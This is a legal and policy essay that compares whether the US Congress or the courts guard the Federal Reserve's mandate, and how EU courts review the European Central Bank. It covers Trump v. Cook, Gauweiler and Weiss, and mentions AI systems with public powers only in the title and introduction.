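# Legislatures or Courts as Guardians of a Central Bank's Mandate: The US, the EU and Limits on AI Systems with Public Powers

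## Two central banks and how their mandates can be changed

A central bank is a public institution that issues a currency and influences the cost of borrowing in it. The United States has the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which Congress created by statute in 1913. The twenty-one EU countries that use the euro share the European Central Bank (ECB), which dates from 1998 and is based on the EU treaties. Each bank's mandate consists of its objectives and the powers its founding law gives it to pursue them, and it may use no other powers. No founding law settles every case in advance, so someone has to decide the limits of the mandate. In the EU, judges have done this. American courts have almost never done so for monetary policy, leaving the decision to Congress and the Fed itself. Any government that gives binding decisions to a body voters cannot dismiss must also choose whether the legislature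 or the courts will guard that body's mandate. Such a body could one day be an AI system with public powers, meaning one whose decisions are legally binding on people.

### What a central bank does, and why politicians stand back

Commercial banks create most of the money people spend. When a bank grants a loan, it credits the borrower's account, and the new deposit is new money. As van 't Klooster (2025) explains in *Central Banks*, the central bank influences this process indirectly. It lends to commercial banks or buys safe assets, and it pays with reserves, the balances that banks hold in accounts with it. The interest it pays on reserves pulls other short-term rates up or down. Higher rates discourage firms and households from borrowing to build factories or buy houses and cars. Spending then slows, and inflation and employment tend to fall, while lower rates have the opposite effects.

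Short-term rates cannot go much below zero, however. After the crash of 2008, and again in the pandemic, both central banks turned to asset purchases, buying bonds on a large scale to lower long-term interest rates or calm markets. Heavy buying raises bond prices, which lowers the return new buyers earn and makes long-term borrowing cheaper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2025), the Fed's balance sheet almost doubled after the pandemic, to $8.9 trillion.

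The usual explanation for why elected politicians give up control of monetary policy is that elections give them a reason to favor short-term gains. A government six months from an election gains from cheap credit now, while much of the inflation arrives after the vote. Officials with long, secure terms have less reason to accept later inflation for an immediate benefit. For this reason, the Fed's governors serve single terms of fourteen years, the president may by statute remove them only "for cause", and the Fed funds itself from its own income, so Congress does not vote on its budget. The Congressional Research Service adds that the argument does not depend on central bankers being wiser than politicians. The Fed has made many mistakes, including its delay in raising rates in 2021, when some members of Congress worried about inflation sooner than it did.

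Central bank independence means that voters who dislike a decision cannot throw out the people who made it. The standard defence, which van 't Klooster traces to the former central banker Paul Tucker among others, is that elected lawmakers have already made the major political choices. They fix the goals and the instruments, and officials only work out how to reach the goals. On this view, the democratic case for independence rests on the mandate. Van 't Klooster doubts that real mandates are specific enough to support it, since they tend to offer central bankers "only the most generic guidance on what to do". In *The Fed Under Fire*, the legal scholar Heynen argues that narrow discretion made up for strong independence and weak accountability before 2008, but that repeated crises then widened that discretion.

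The boundary of a central bank's mandate is the line between what the law lets the bank do and what it leaves to others. This boundary matters however much discretion central bankers really have, because it keeps narrow discretion from widening and is one of the few limits left on wide discretion.

### The two texts

Congress wrote the Fed's present objectives in 1977, and the Federal Reserve publishes them as *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*. The ECB's objectives are in Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (consolidated version, European Union, 2016). Each central bank also works under a separate rule about government debt, which is in the Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations* for the Fed and in Article 123 of the same treaty for the ECB.

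| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Statute | Treaty |
| Objectives | "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" | Price stability; support for the EU's general economic policies |
| Order of priority | None given | Price stability first; the rest "without prejudice" to it |
| Inflation target in the law | None (the Fed chose 2%) | None (the ECB chose 2%) |
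| Government debt | May buy it "only in the open market" | May not lend to public authorities or buy debt "directly from them" |

The best-known difference is that only the ECB's objectives are ranked. When inflation and unemployment are both high, the Fed must choose which to fight without guidance from its statute, while the treaty requires the ECB to put price stability first. The ECB must also support policies that serve the EU's general aims, which include full employment and much else, so its secondary objective is vaguer than anything in section 2A.

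The two central banks' rules on government debt are much more alike than their objectives. Both sets of rules exist to prevent monetary financing, in which a central bank pays for government spending. Both still let the central bank buy government bonds from private investors.

The loose wording of the American objectives was a political outcome. The Richmond Fed (2011), one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, recounts that Congress debated more ambitious plans before it settled on the 1977 text. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, with government jobs to make up any shortfall, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. Section 2A as enacted contains neither. It does instruct the Fed to maintain the long-run growth of "the monetary and credit aggregates", roughly the quantity of money and lending. The Fed now targets interest rates instead of the money supply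 because it considers the demand for money too erratic to be a useful guide. Congress did not have to amend the text for this to happen, and it is open to argument whether the practice departs from the statute or is a sensible way of carrying it out.

### Two routes of amendment

Congress can change the Fed's mandate as it can any other statute. The last sentence of the original act, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 31. Reservation of right to amend*, expressly reserves the right to "amend, alter, or repeal" it. A bill needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, but opponents in the Senate can hold up most bills by refusing to let debate end (the filibuster). Ballotpedia's *Filibuster and reconciliation in the United States Congress* records that since 1975 ending debate has taken three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100. One party rarely has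 that many seats, so a change of mandate usually needs votes from both parties. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

The 60-vote hurdle is only a Senate rule, and the Senate has changed it several times. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reports that Democrats, who are about to take control of the chamber, disagree over whether to change it again. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that President Trump's veto could limit the effect of even a sweeping change until 2029.

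Lawmakers have tried to change the Fed's mandate through legislation. In May 2026 a House committee took up a bill, H.R. 5396, that would make price stability the Fed's sole objective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026). Earlier attempts to drop employment from the mandate failed.

Congress has changed the debt rule much more often, each time by ordinary legislation. The Fed bought securities directly from the Treasury from 1917 until 1935, when Congress confined it to the open market. *Direct Purchases of U.S. Treasury Securities by Federal Reserve Banks* (Garbade, 2014) describes what followed. In 1942, when the government had a world war to pay for, the first proposal was to delete the restriction, but Congress instead chose an exemption capped at $5 billion outstanding at any one time. In 1947 a House committee declined to make the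 exemption permanent and gave it an expiry date so that Congress would have to review it. Congress kept renewing it until 1981, then let it lapse. By then the Treasury had other ways to cover temporary cash shortfalls, and it had also used the exemption for a purpose nobody had planned for, borrowing ahead of a cut in the debt ceiling.

The ECB's mandate is entrenched, meaning that it is harder to change than an ordinary law. Under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state's government, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) can propose an amendment. The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, decides by simple majority whether to examine it. If it agrees, it normally calls a convention of national parliamentarians, leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission, which must reach its recommendation by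 consensus. The European Council must also consult the ECB on institutional changes in the monetary area. A conference of governments must then agree on the amendment "by common accord", and every member state must ratify it under its own constitution, usually by a parliamentary vote and in some countries by referendum. If four-fifths of member states have ratified the amendment after two years and others have had difficulty doing so, the matter returns to the European Council, but the remaining states can still veto the amendment.

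A simplified procedure skips the convention and the conference. It can be used to amend the part of the treaty that contains Articles 123 and 127, as long as the change does not add to the EU's powers. The leaders must still agree unanimously, and every member state must approve the change. Because only twenty-one of the EU's twenty-seven members use the euro, six countries with their own currencies can each block such a change to the euro's central bank. Some of the ECB's more technical rules are easier to change.

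*När spelreglerna skrivs om*, a study from SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy, notes that member states have nonetheless revised the EU treaties many times, though it describes the ordinary procedure as extensive and time-consuming. In the US, 41 senators can block a change to the Fed's mandate, as can the president unless Congress musters the two-thirds vote to override a veto, whereas in the EU a single national parliament can block a treaty amendment by voting it down.

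### Writing, interpreting and enforcing the boundary

Policing a central bank can mean any of three jobs: writing the limits of its mandate by adopting or amending the founding law, interpreting how that law applies to a particular act, or enforcing it by making the bank stop or penalizing it for continuing. Legislative policing keeps a body within its mandate through oversight and amendment, and judicial policing does so through court rulings on whether the body's acts are lawful. Neither covers all three jobs by itself.

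Suppose a central bank announces that it will buy a large quantity of its government's bonds over the next year. The government sells new bonds to banks and pension funds at auction, as usual. Some weeks later, the central bank buys the same kind of bonds from those investors and pays with newly created reserves. The central bank explains that inflation is below target and that it wants long-term interest rates to come down. Critics reply that the investors bought the bonds only because they knew they could sell them to the central bank, which is therefore funding the government indirectly.

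The letter of the law favours both central banks because neither bought anything directly from the government, but this doesn't settle the complaint. Garbade calls the hope that the 1935 ban on direct purchases would restrain deficits "clearly fallacious" so long as the Fed could buy the same securities in the market. The harder question is therefore what the purchases are for, and the answer depends much more on the broad objectives than on the debt rule.

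In the United States, Congress wrote both the debt rule and the objectives, but the Fed does most of the interpreting. Its policy committee decides what stable prices and maximum employment require, and its lawyers advise on what the statute allows. *Judicial review of the ECB and the Federal Reserve* (Letzler and Waibel, 2025) observes that most of these legal opinions are not public. A critic who wants a court to rule must first establish standing, the right to bring a case, which in American federal courts usually requires a personal injury. Objecting as a citizen to the way the Fed runs the economy does not qualify. Even when critics have had a better claim, courts have long tended to leave monetary policy alone. Enforcement therefore falls to Congress, which can question the Fed's officials at hearings, require reports from them and, if it has the votes, amend the act. The Fed also presents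 itself as acting under Congress's authority. Its *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), part of a report it submitted to Congress in July, opens with its commitment to a "statutory mandate from Congress".

The EU's member states jointly set the limits of the ECB's mandate in the treaties. The ECB interprets those limits first, but the EU Court of Justice has the final word on what the treaties mean, and the ECB's statute expressly allows that court to review the bank's acts. Critics can also sue in a national court, which may then refer questions of EU law to the EU Court of Justice. This is unusually easy in Germany, where anyone with the right to vote can bring a complaint about the ECB to the Constitutional Court. That court also claims the power to reject EU acts itself, and in 2020 it used that power against ECB bond purchases. Parliamentary oversight is weaker than in the US, because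 the ECB reports to the European Parliament but the Parliament cannot rewrite the bank's mandate. Letzler and Waibel see judicial review as the counterweight to the ECB's independence and its position outside any single country's system of checks and balances.

Judges who take such a case have to decide whether the purchases are ultra vires, meaning beyond the central bank's legal powers. In principle, the legality of a purchase doesn't depend on whether it is wise. But the two questions are hard to separate when the objectives are this broad, because a court has to examine inflation forecasts to judge whether a programme really serves price stability. The outcome therefore depends largely on deference, a court's acceptance of an expert body's judgement unless it is clearly wrong. A very deferential court will allow almost any purchase for which the central bank offers a plausible economic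 reason, while a court that defers little comes close to making monetary policy itself.

The rules of amendment also determine how a court's mistake can be corrected. If an American court held that the Fed could not buy government bonds in the open market, Congress could override the ruling by passing an ordinary statute. If the EU Court of Justice read the treaties as barring the ECB from doing the same, its reading would stand until the court changed its mind or all twenty-seven member states ratified a treaty amendment.

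## The case for leaving the limits to the legislature

Congress can correct the Fed with an ordinary statute, and American judges have mostly said that court review would add delay and error. Defenders of this arrangement want Congress, rather than the Fed itself, to judge the Fed's powers. They think Congress already has that job, that its members answer to voters for how they do it, and that courts are too slow and know too little economics to do it better.

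### The Fed as Congress's agent

The Constitution gives Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value, and Congress has delegated part of that power to a central bank. Heynen therefore describes the Fed as an agent of Congress, with authority to carry out specific tasks. An agent's employer normally decides whether the agent has gone too far. If Congress dislikes the Fed's reasons for buying bonds, it can forbid the purchases, cap them or give them an expiry date. It can also endorse the purchases by amending the Federal Reserve Act to make clear that they are allowed. A court can rule only on whether the existing text allows them, even if that text is decades old and its drafters never imagined such a programme.

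Congress may also act for reasons that a judge must ignore. A purchase programme can be lawful and still help the owners of shares and houses more than anyone else. Legislators can object to that, and voters can reward or punish them for it at the next election. Federal judges serve for life, so voters could not remove a judge who misread the economy and blocked a purchase programme in a recession.

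Letzler and Waibel argue that courts should defer more to an independent central bank than to an agency that takes orders from politicians, because courts and independent central banks are both countermajoritarian. Their members can defy the current majority without losing their posts. Moving a decision from unelected economists to unelected judges gives voters no more say, even though a body beyond voters' reach might seem to need more outside checking. If the judges are worse at making the decision, the move is a loss. The argument holds as long as elected politicians are actually watching the central bank.

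### Why courts turn plaintiffs away

In the leading case, *Raichle v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1929), an investor sued one of the Fed's regional banks for keeping money tight. Letzler and Waibel recount that the investor accused the bank of trying to reduce the volume of brokers' loans, which financed share purchases.

Raichle relied on *American Bank & Trust Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank*, a dispute that had reached the Supreme Court eight years earlier. Some state banks had stayed outside the Federal Reserve System to charge higher fees than the Fed permitted. They accused their regional Reserve Bank of trying to ruin them or force them to join by saving up their customers' checks and presenting them all at once, in amounts that might exceed the banks' cash. Justice Holmes wrote that Congress had not meant to sanction "this sort of warfare".

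Judge Augustus Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, thought Raichle's complaint was different. Open market sales and discount rates (what the Fed charges banks that borrow from it) affect everyone who uses credit. Hand called having to defend them in court "an unthinkable burden" on a banking system, and the idea of correcting discount rates by judicial decree "almost grotesque". Money markets can change from hour to hour, so the problem would usually have passed before a court had identified it. Under the two rulings, a court can protect a bank that the Fed has singled out for harm, but it cannot rule on the general price of credit. The Supreme Court never reviewed Hand's decision, and Letzler and Waibel find that it still broadly describes the law.

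Later plaintiffs instead challenged the voting membership of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. Seven of its twelve votes belong to the Fed's governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five belong to presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, who take office without a Senate vote. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior federal officers, so if the five are such officers, they have no right to vote on monetary policy.

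In *Riegle v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1981), Senator Donald Riegle of Michigan argued that the way the committee's five Reserve Bank members were chosen deprived senators of their vote on them. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that Riegle had standing but dismissed the case under equitable discretion, a court's freedom to withhold certain remedies even from someone with a valid claim. Riegle could introduce a bill to change the committee's membership, and the judges did not want to intervene in a dispute he could take up with other senators.

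In *Committee for Monetary Reform v. Board of Governors* (1985), private businesses and individuals who blamed the Fed for high interest rates and economic instability brought the same constitutional challenge. The Washington court held that they lacked standing because interest rates depend on many things besides the Fed, and they could not show that monetary policy would have been different without the five votes. The plaintiffs also argued that they should not have to prove such a link in a separation-of-powers case. The court allowed that exception only for people directly under the agency's authority, and the Fed's Open Market Committee does not regulate ordinary borrowers.

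Senator John Melcher of Montana then brought *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1987) before the same court. He argued that because private citizens could not sue, a senator had to be able to. The judges again refused to hear the case, writing that it would be "an abuse of discretion" for a court to do so if a legislator could get substantial relief from colleagues through legislation.

After *Melcher*, it was hard to see who could still sue. A business may have suffered a loss but cannot prove its cause, and a senator can seek a remedy through legislation instead. One senator can hardly count on that remedy, because a bill needs many other votes. Defenders of the doctrine would reply that a senator who cannot persuade enough colleagues has lost a political argument and should not be able to win it in court.

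A plaintiff with a provable injury would face one more obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind most lawsuits against federal agencies, generally provides for review of "final agency action". Courts look for a decision that fixes someone's rights or duties, such as a fine, a licence or a regulation. At eight meetings a year, the committee issues an order to the Fed's own trading desk about the interest rate to aim for. The order does not bind borrowers, although their borrowing costs may rise the same afternoon. Letzler and Waibel observe that these orders fit neither of the act's main categories, rulemaking and adjudication. They might count as "informal adjudications", in which case the committee would in theory have to show that it had acted rationally. In practice, courts leave the orders alone, and Letzler and Waibel conclude that the Fed has never faced significant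 judicial review of its monetary policy.

### When Congress does nothing

One objection to relying on Congress is that it may not enforce the limits. The Fed can act first, and whoever wants to stop it then has to assemble a coalition large enough to pass a bill. Because a bill is so easy to block, Congress may leave a Fed programme alone even when most of its members think it unlawful, so its silence is weak evidence of consent.

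In the meantime the Fed's own lawyers decide what the act allows, mostly in private. Letzler and Waibel describe how, in December 2023, the finance professor Imre Kuvvet obtained excerpts from the Fed's "Doomsday Book", an internal collection of legal authorities on its powers in a crisis. Kuvvet found that the New York Fed read those powers more broadly than the Board of Governors in Washington, and sometimes relied on past "practice" where the statute gave no clear authority. In crises New York's view has tended to win. If practice can serve as authority, and neither Congress nor a court objects, the Fed can enlarge its mandate through its own actions.

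Defenders can answer that Fed officials testify before Congress regularly and know it could amend the act, so they may hold back even without a bill. This is probably partly true, but pressure at hearings has limits. Interest rates soared under Paul Volcker soon after Congress had added maximum employment to the Fed's objectives. Members complained that he was ignoring the new objective, but he deflected the criticism.

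Heynen argues that Congress should stop being passive and amend the Federal Reserve Act. In Heynen's account, the Fed's wider discretion since 2008 provoked a political backlash. The Trump administration threatened to remove the Fed's chair, tried to fire a governor and floated the idea of a "shadow chair". Heynen accepts that the Fed needs reining in but thinks presidential control would be self-defeating, because it would damage the independence that makes the Fed effective. The amendments should instead state that independence more clearly and narrow the Fed's discretion in disputed areas outside its core work of monetary policy and bank regulation.

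To support the proposal, Heynen compares the Fed with the ECB. No legislature oversees the ECB as Congress oversees the Fed, yet the ECB's role has grown too. It joined the EU's monitoring of risks to the whole financial system in 2010 and became the euro area's banking supervisor in 2013. During the debt crisis it also helped the Commission and the International Monetary Fund negotiate and monitor loans to struggling countries. Both central banks gained responsibilities in the same decade despite having very different guardians, which suggests that crises drive much of the growth regardless of who enforces the limits.

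The proposal's weak point is that it relies on Congress, whose inaction caused the problem. A clearer promise of independence would also still be an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could repeal it. Combining the two changes in one bill may help, since it would offer something to both members who fear the president and members who distrust the Fed.

### Two rulings that may invite new suits

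The courts may not stay out forever. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Days later, the Court decided *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, in which a North Dakota truck stop challenged a Fed rule on debit-card fees that was older than the business. Until then, plaintiffs had six years from the date of a rule to challenge it. The Court held that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge an old rule.

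Letzler and Waibel ask whether *Raichle* is still good law after these decisions. They can imagine someone challenging interest rates again, or a failing bank suing for a rescue. The Fed may make emergency loans only against collateral that is "to the satisfaction of" the Reserve Bank concerned. Before 2024, courts would clearly have deferred to the Fed's view of the collateral.

For interest rates the danger looks smaller to me than for bailouts, because Hand decided *Raichle* 55 years before Chevron deference existed.

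Its reasoning did not depend on that rule. The obstacles of standing, final action and equitable discretion also remain. *Corner Post* helps people who challenge published regulations, but an interest-rate decision lasts only until the committee changes it. A bank that asked for a loan and did not get one would have a much clearer injury. Even then, *Loper Bright* recognizes that Congress sometimes leaves a matter to an agency's discretion, and the court then decides only the outer limits of that discretion. The words "to the satisfaction of" look like such a grant.

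Challenges to the Fed's structure may be the more serious threat. Letzler and Waibel note that scholars and politicians have debated for years whether Congress delegated too much, whether a partly private institution may hold public power, and whether the president must have more control over who sits on the committee. They cite Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, who warned in May 2024 that the Supreme Court could apply its reasoning about other agencies to strike down the Fed's structure or its employment objective. Two years later the Court ruled on one of these questions, the president's power to remove a governor.

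### *Trump v. Cook*

On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. Pulte alleged that in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed, Cook had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Cook denies it. Less than half an hour after the letter was published, President Trump demanded her resignation on social media, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook sued, and on 9 September a trial court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

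The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, which included Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Because the order was temporary, the formal question was whether the government was likely to win in the end, but the majority also settled several points of law.

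The government's boldest argument was that only the president could judge what counts as "cause" for removal, without court review. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, short of impeachment by Congress, but held that courts must decide what "cause" means in the statute. Congress could have let presidents dismiss governors at will or barred courts from reviewing dismissals, but it had done neither. *Loper Bright*, which might have exposed the Fed to lawsuits, helped to protect one of its governors in this case, because Roberts cited it for the duty of judges to interpret statutes independently.

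The Supreme Court did not fully define "cause". The government wanted it to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to a short list of failings, such as neglect of duty, which would have excluded a governor's private conduct before taking office. The majority rejected both readings and called for a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A court should ask whether the charge shows the governor is unfit for the post, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement.

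The majority decided the application on procedure. Shortly before Congress created the Fed in 1913, the Supreme Court had said that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal, and the majority read that rule into the Federal Reserve Act. The president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline. An exchange of documents may be enough, and a governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" met none of the requirements.

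Justice Thomas, in dissent, would have gone much further than the government and held the removal protection unconstitutional. Roberts replied that Congress had also kept the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, free of presidential control. Thomas objected that those banks held no sovereign power and did not officially set monetary policy, and that the Fed's designers had modeled it on Germany's central bank. Roberts conceded that the Fed is more powerful than its predecessors but thought the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy had survived. Given the history Thomas cites, the early banks look less like the Fed than the majority suggests, so the ruling depends heavily on that principle.

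The other dissenters objected mainly that the majority had decided too much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, criticized the majority for resolving new and complicated questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was not at issue in the case.

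The timing supports part of Hand's argument. The trial court took about two weeks to protect Cook temporarily, but the Supreme Court did not rule on that protection until ten months after the dismissal. The Open Market Committee meets eight times a year, so it would have considered interest rates six or seven times in that period. A court can keep a governor in post for ten months without deciding anything about the economy, but if it froze an interest rate for that long while it considered whether the rate was lawful, it would be making monetary policy. Judges also know much more about dismissals than about monetary policy. To interpret "cause", Roberts could draw on a line of cases going back to 1615, but judges have no comparable body of law on what "maximum employment" requires.

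### What has happened since

The Supreme Court left the president free to try again with proper notice and a hearing. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on 9 October Trump set up a committee to investigate the charges and called Cook to a White House hearing in early November. Its three members all owe their current posts to the president: Kevin Hassett, the chief White House economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who leads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on 6 November both sides asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit.

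Cook has refused to attend the hearing. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes a letter, released on 17 November, in which Cook's lawyer called the committee "a façade" for a decision already made. The administration had warned that the committee might draw adverse inferences from a refusal. The administration has now scheduled the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). If Trump dismisses Cook again, the courts will probably have to decide whether the mortgage allegations are true and whether they amount to cause, questions the courts avoided in June.

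### Who holds office and what the office may do

On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court removed the same protection from most comparable officials. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*, reports that the justices voted six to three to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the new rule that presidents may remove senior executive officials at will. The Court left some questions open, such as whether the rule applies to judges on specialized tribunals like the Tax Court.

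Justices on both sides of *Cook* saw a conflict between the two rulings. Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, wrote of "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Sotomayor, who joined the *Cook* majority, dissented in *Slaughter* and accused the Court of "a half-baked theory of executive power", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports.

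Neither case was about how far an agency's mandate reaches. Nobody asked the justices whether the Fed had bought too many bonds or misread "stable prices", and Cook's victory leaves the committee's freedom to set rates unchanged. *Riegle* and *Melcher* were also about who may vote on the committee, yet the courts turned those senators away. Unlike the senators, Cook stood to lose her job, a personal injury she could not remedy by introducing a bill.

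The removal cases still matter for the mandate because Fed officials do most of the interpreting. If presidents could dismiss governors at will, they could press them to read the objectives as the president wished, and the Fed, though Congress's agent, would in effect be working for the president. Roberts presented the ruling as a defence of Congress's choice: "Any change in that scheme must come from Congress, not the courts." According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could now list the permissible causes for removal, set the hearing procedure or drop the hearing requirement, or repeal the protection entirely.

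One footnote in *Cook* does address the mandate, and it limits Congress. Roberts wrote that the Supreme Court was upholding the Fed with its existing powers, not suggesting that Congress could give it further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), one important open question is how much executive power the Fed may hold while its governors keep their protection from dismissal. If Congress put the Fed in charge of a field of regulation far from monetary policy, a company subject to the new rules could argue that the governors had lost that protection. The company would have the personal injury that Raichle's successors could not prove, and a court would have to decide how far beyond monetary policy Congress may extend the Fed's mandate.

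## The case for leaving the limits to the courts

The argument for trusting Congress with the Fed's limits relies on a single elected legislature that created the central bank and can rewrite its powers. The ECB has no such legislature above it, and no government may give it orders. If the ECB exceeds its mandate, a court may be the only body that can intervene.

### Powers on a list

Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties, and the states keep everything else. The countries that use the euro gave up monetary policy completely. They kept economic policy, which includes taxes and public spending, and let the EU do little more than coordinate it. The ECB may support the economic policies of others but may not run one of its own, so someone has to decide where monetary policy ends.

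The fullest judicial argument for giving courts the job of enforcing the limits is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). The eight judges, among them Peter Huber, started from the principle that citizens must be able to trace every act of public authority in Germany back to themselves. The German parliament, the Bundestag, may transfer powers to the EU, although this gives voters less say over them, but it may not transfer the power to decide how far those powers reach, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. An institution that could set its own limits could keep taking over matters that voters still control, without anyone ever having voted for this.

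The ECB's independence makes the problem worse. A minister who answers to a parliament can correct an ordinary agency that strays, but nobody can correct the ECB in this way. The German judges therefore concluded that its mandate must have strict limits and that courts must fully review whether it respects them. In their view, independence protects how the ECB uses its powers but does not entitle it to define them. The ECB does not dispute that courts may review its acts. In the speech *The rule of law as a constitutional pillar of European central banking*, Elderson (2025), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, described its discretion as lying "within the bounds of the law – not beyond it".

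Under the principle of conferral, a court that finds the ECB making economic policy returns the matter to national governments and parliaments, which voters can dismiss, rather than setting the policy itself. This is an answer to the objection from defenders of the American arrangement that court review only moves a decision from unelected economists to unelected judges. Bobić (2024), in *Theorising Judicial Review in the Economic and Monetary Union*, adds that the usual complaint about unelected judges is about their review of laws passed by elected representatives. Most people accept that courts may review administrators, because administrators are unelected too.

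Bobić, who works at the EU Court of Justice, also doubts that parliaments can always enforce the limits. During the debt crisis, the Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (the Troika) set the conditions for emergency loans. National parliaments had little choice but to accept them, so judges who deferred to the political process were relying on a process that had largely stopped working. However, the courts' record is thin. The EU Court of Justice eventually held that the Commission and the ECB must respect fundamental rights when they act in the Troika, but Bobić notes that it has yet to find a violation.

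The German judges also argued that the wider the ECB's mandate, the more governments and other interested parties stand to gain by putting pressure on it. A central banker who can say that the law forbids a purchase is better able to resist that pressure than one who can only say that it would be unwise.

### *Gauweiler*: a promise to buy bonds

In September 2012, with several euro countries struggling to borrow, the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme to buy the bonds of countries that had accepted a rescue loan and were keeping to its conditions. The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on how many it would buy. The stated aim was to make its monetary policy work across the whole euro area. The announcement calmed the markets before the ECB had bought any bonds.

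In Germany, the politician Peter Gauweiler, the Left Party's members in the Bundestag and a group with more than 11,000 supporters challenged the programme. They argued that it exceeded the ECB's mandate and amounted to monetary financing. According to an EU Court of Justice press release, both the complainants and the German judges suspected that the programme's true purpose was to make the ECB a lender of last resort to governments. In January 2014 the German Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, its first referral to that court (Hinarejos 2015).

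Before the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the bonds, it had to address its relationship with the German court. *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) recounts that the Italian government urged the EU judges not to answer the German court's questions, because that court did not accept that their answer would be final. The judges replied that such rulings bind the national court that requests them, and went on to decide the case.

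The EU judges upheld the programme. They classified a measure as monetary or economic policy mainly by its objective and instruments. The ECB was pursuing a monetary objective, and its statute allows it to buy bonds in the market. The purchases would also make borrowing cheaper for some governments, but the judges considered this an indirect effect, which could not turn monetary policy into economic policy.

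They did attach conditions. The programme had to be proportionate to its aim, and the ECB could not let governments be certain that it would buy their new bonds, because that would have had the same effect as buying the bonds directly from them.

In June 2016 the German Constitutional Court accepted the EU court's ruling but openly expressed misgivings. The EU judges had believed what the ECB said about its aims, allowed it wide discretion and reviewed its use of that discretion lightly. The German judges warned that an EU institution treated this way could set the scope of its own powers.

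### *Weiss*: effects that everyone could foresee

By then the ECB was running a much larger programme, the Public Sector Purchase Programme. *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) sets out the ECB's reasons for starting it in 2015. Inflation was drifting towards historic lows, the ECB's interest rates were about as low as they could go, and buying private-sector assets had not done enough. The new programme and two smaller ones were to buy €60 billion of assets a month between them. Public-sector purchases alone eventually passed €2 trillion. The ECB divided these purchases according to each country's share in its capital, so the programme did not single out countries in trouble as the 2012 programme had.

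Heinrich Weiss, Gauweiler and more than 1,700 others complained to the German Constitutional Court, which sent new questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2017. The German court also proposed a stricter definition of an indirect effect. In its view, an economic effect such as cheaper borrowing for governments should not count as indirect if the ECB could foresee it with certainty and knowingly accepted it, and if it mattered at least as much as the monetary aim.

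The EU judges, with Bay Larsen again as rapporteur, rejected this definition in December 2018. Monetary policy works by changing how much people and firms borrow, spend and save, and it always alters what governments pay to borrow. If the ECB could not use a measure whose economic effects it foresaw, it could hardly use its instruments, especially in a crisis that threatened deflation. This powerful argument makes any sharp legal line between monetary and economic policy look artificial.

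The EU judges still had to decide whether the programme was proportionate. Under German law, that question has three parts: whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefits are worth the harm. On the first two, the judges looked only for a "manifest error", an obvious mistake. They noted that inflation was far below the ECB's target of just under 2%, that other central banks had bought bonds in similar conditions, and that studies suggested such purchases could raise inflation. They found nothing to show that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well.

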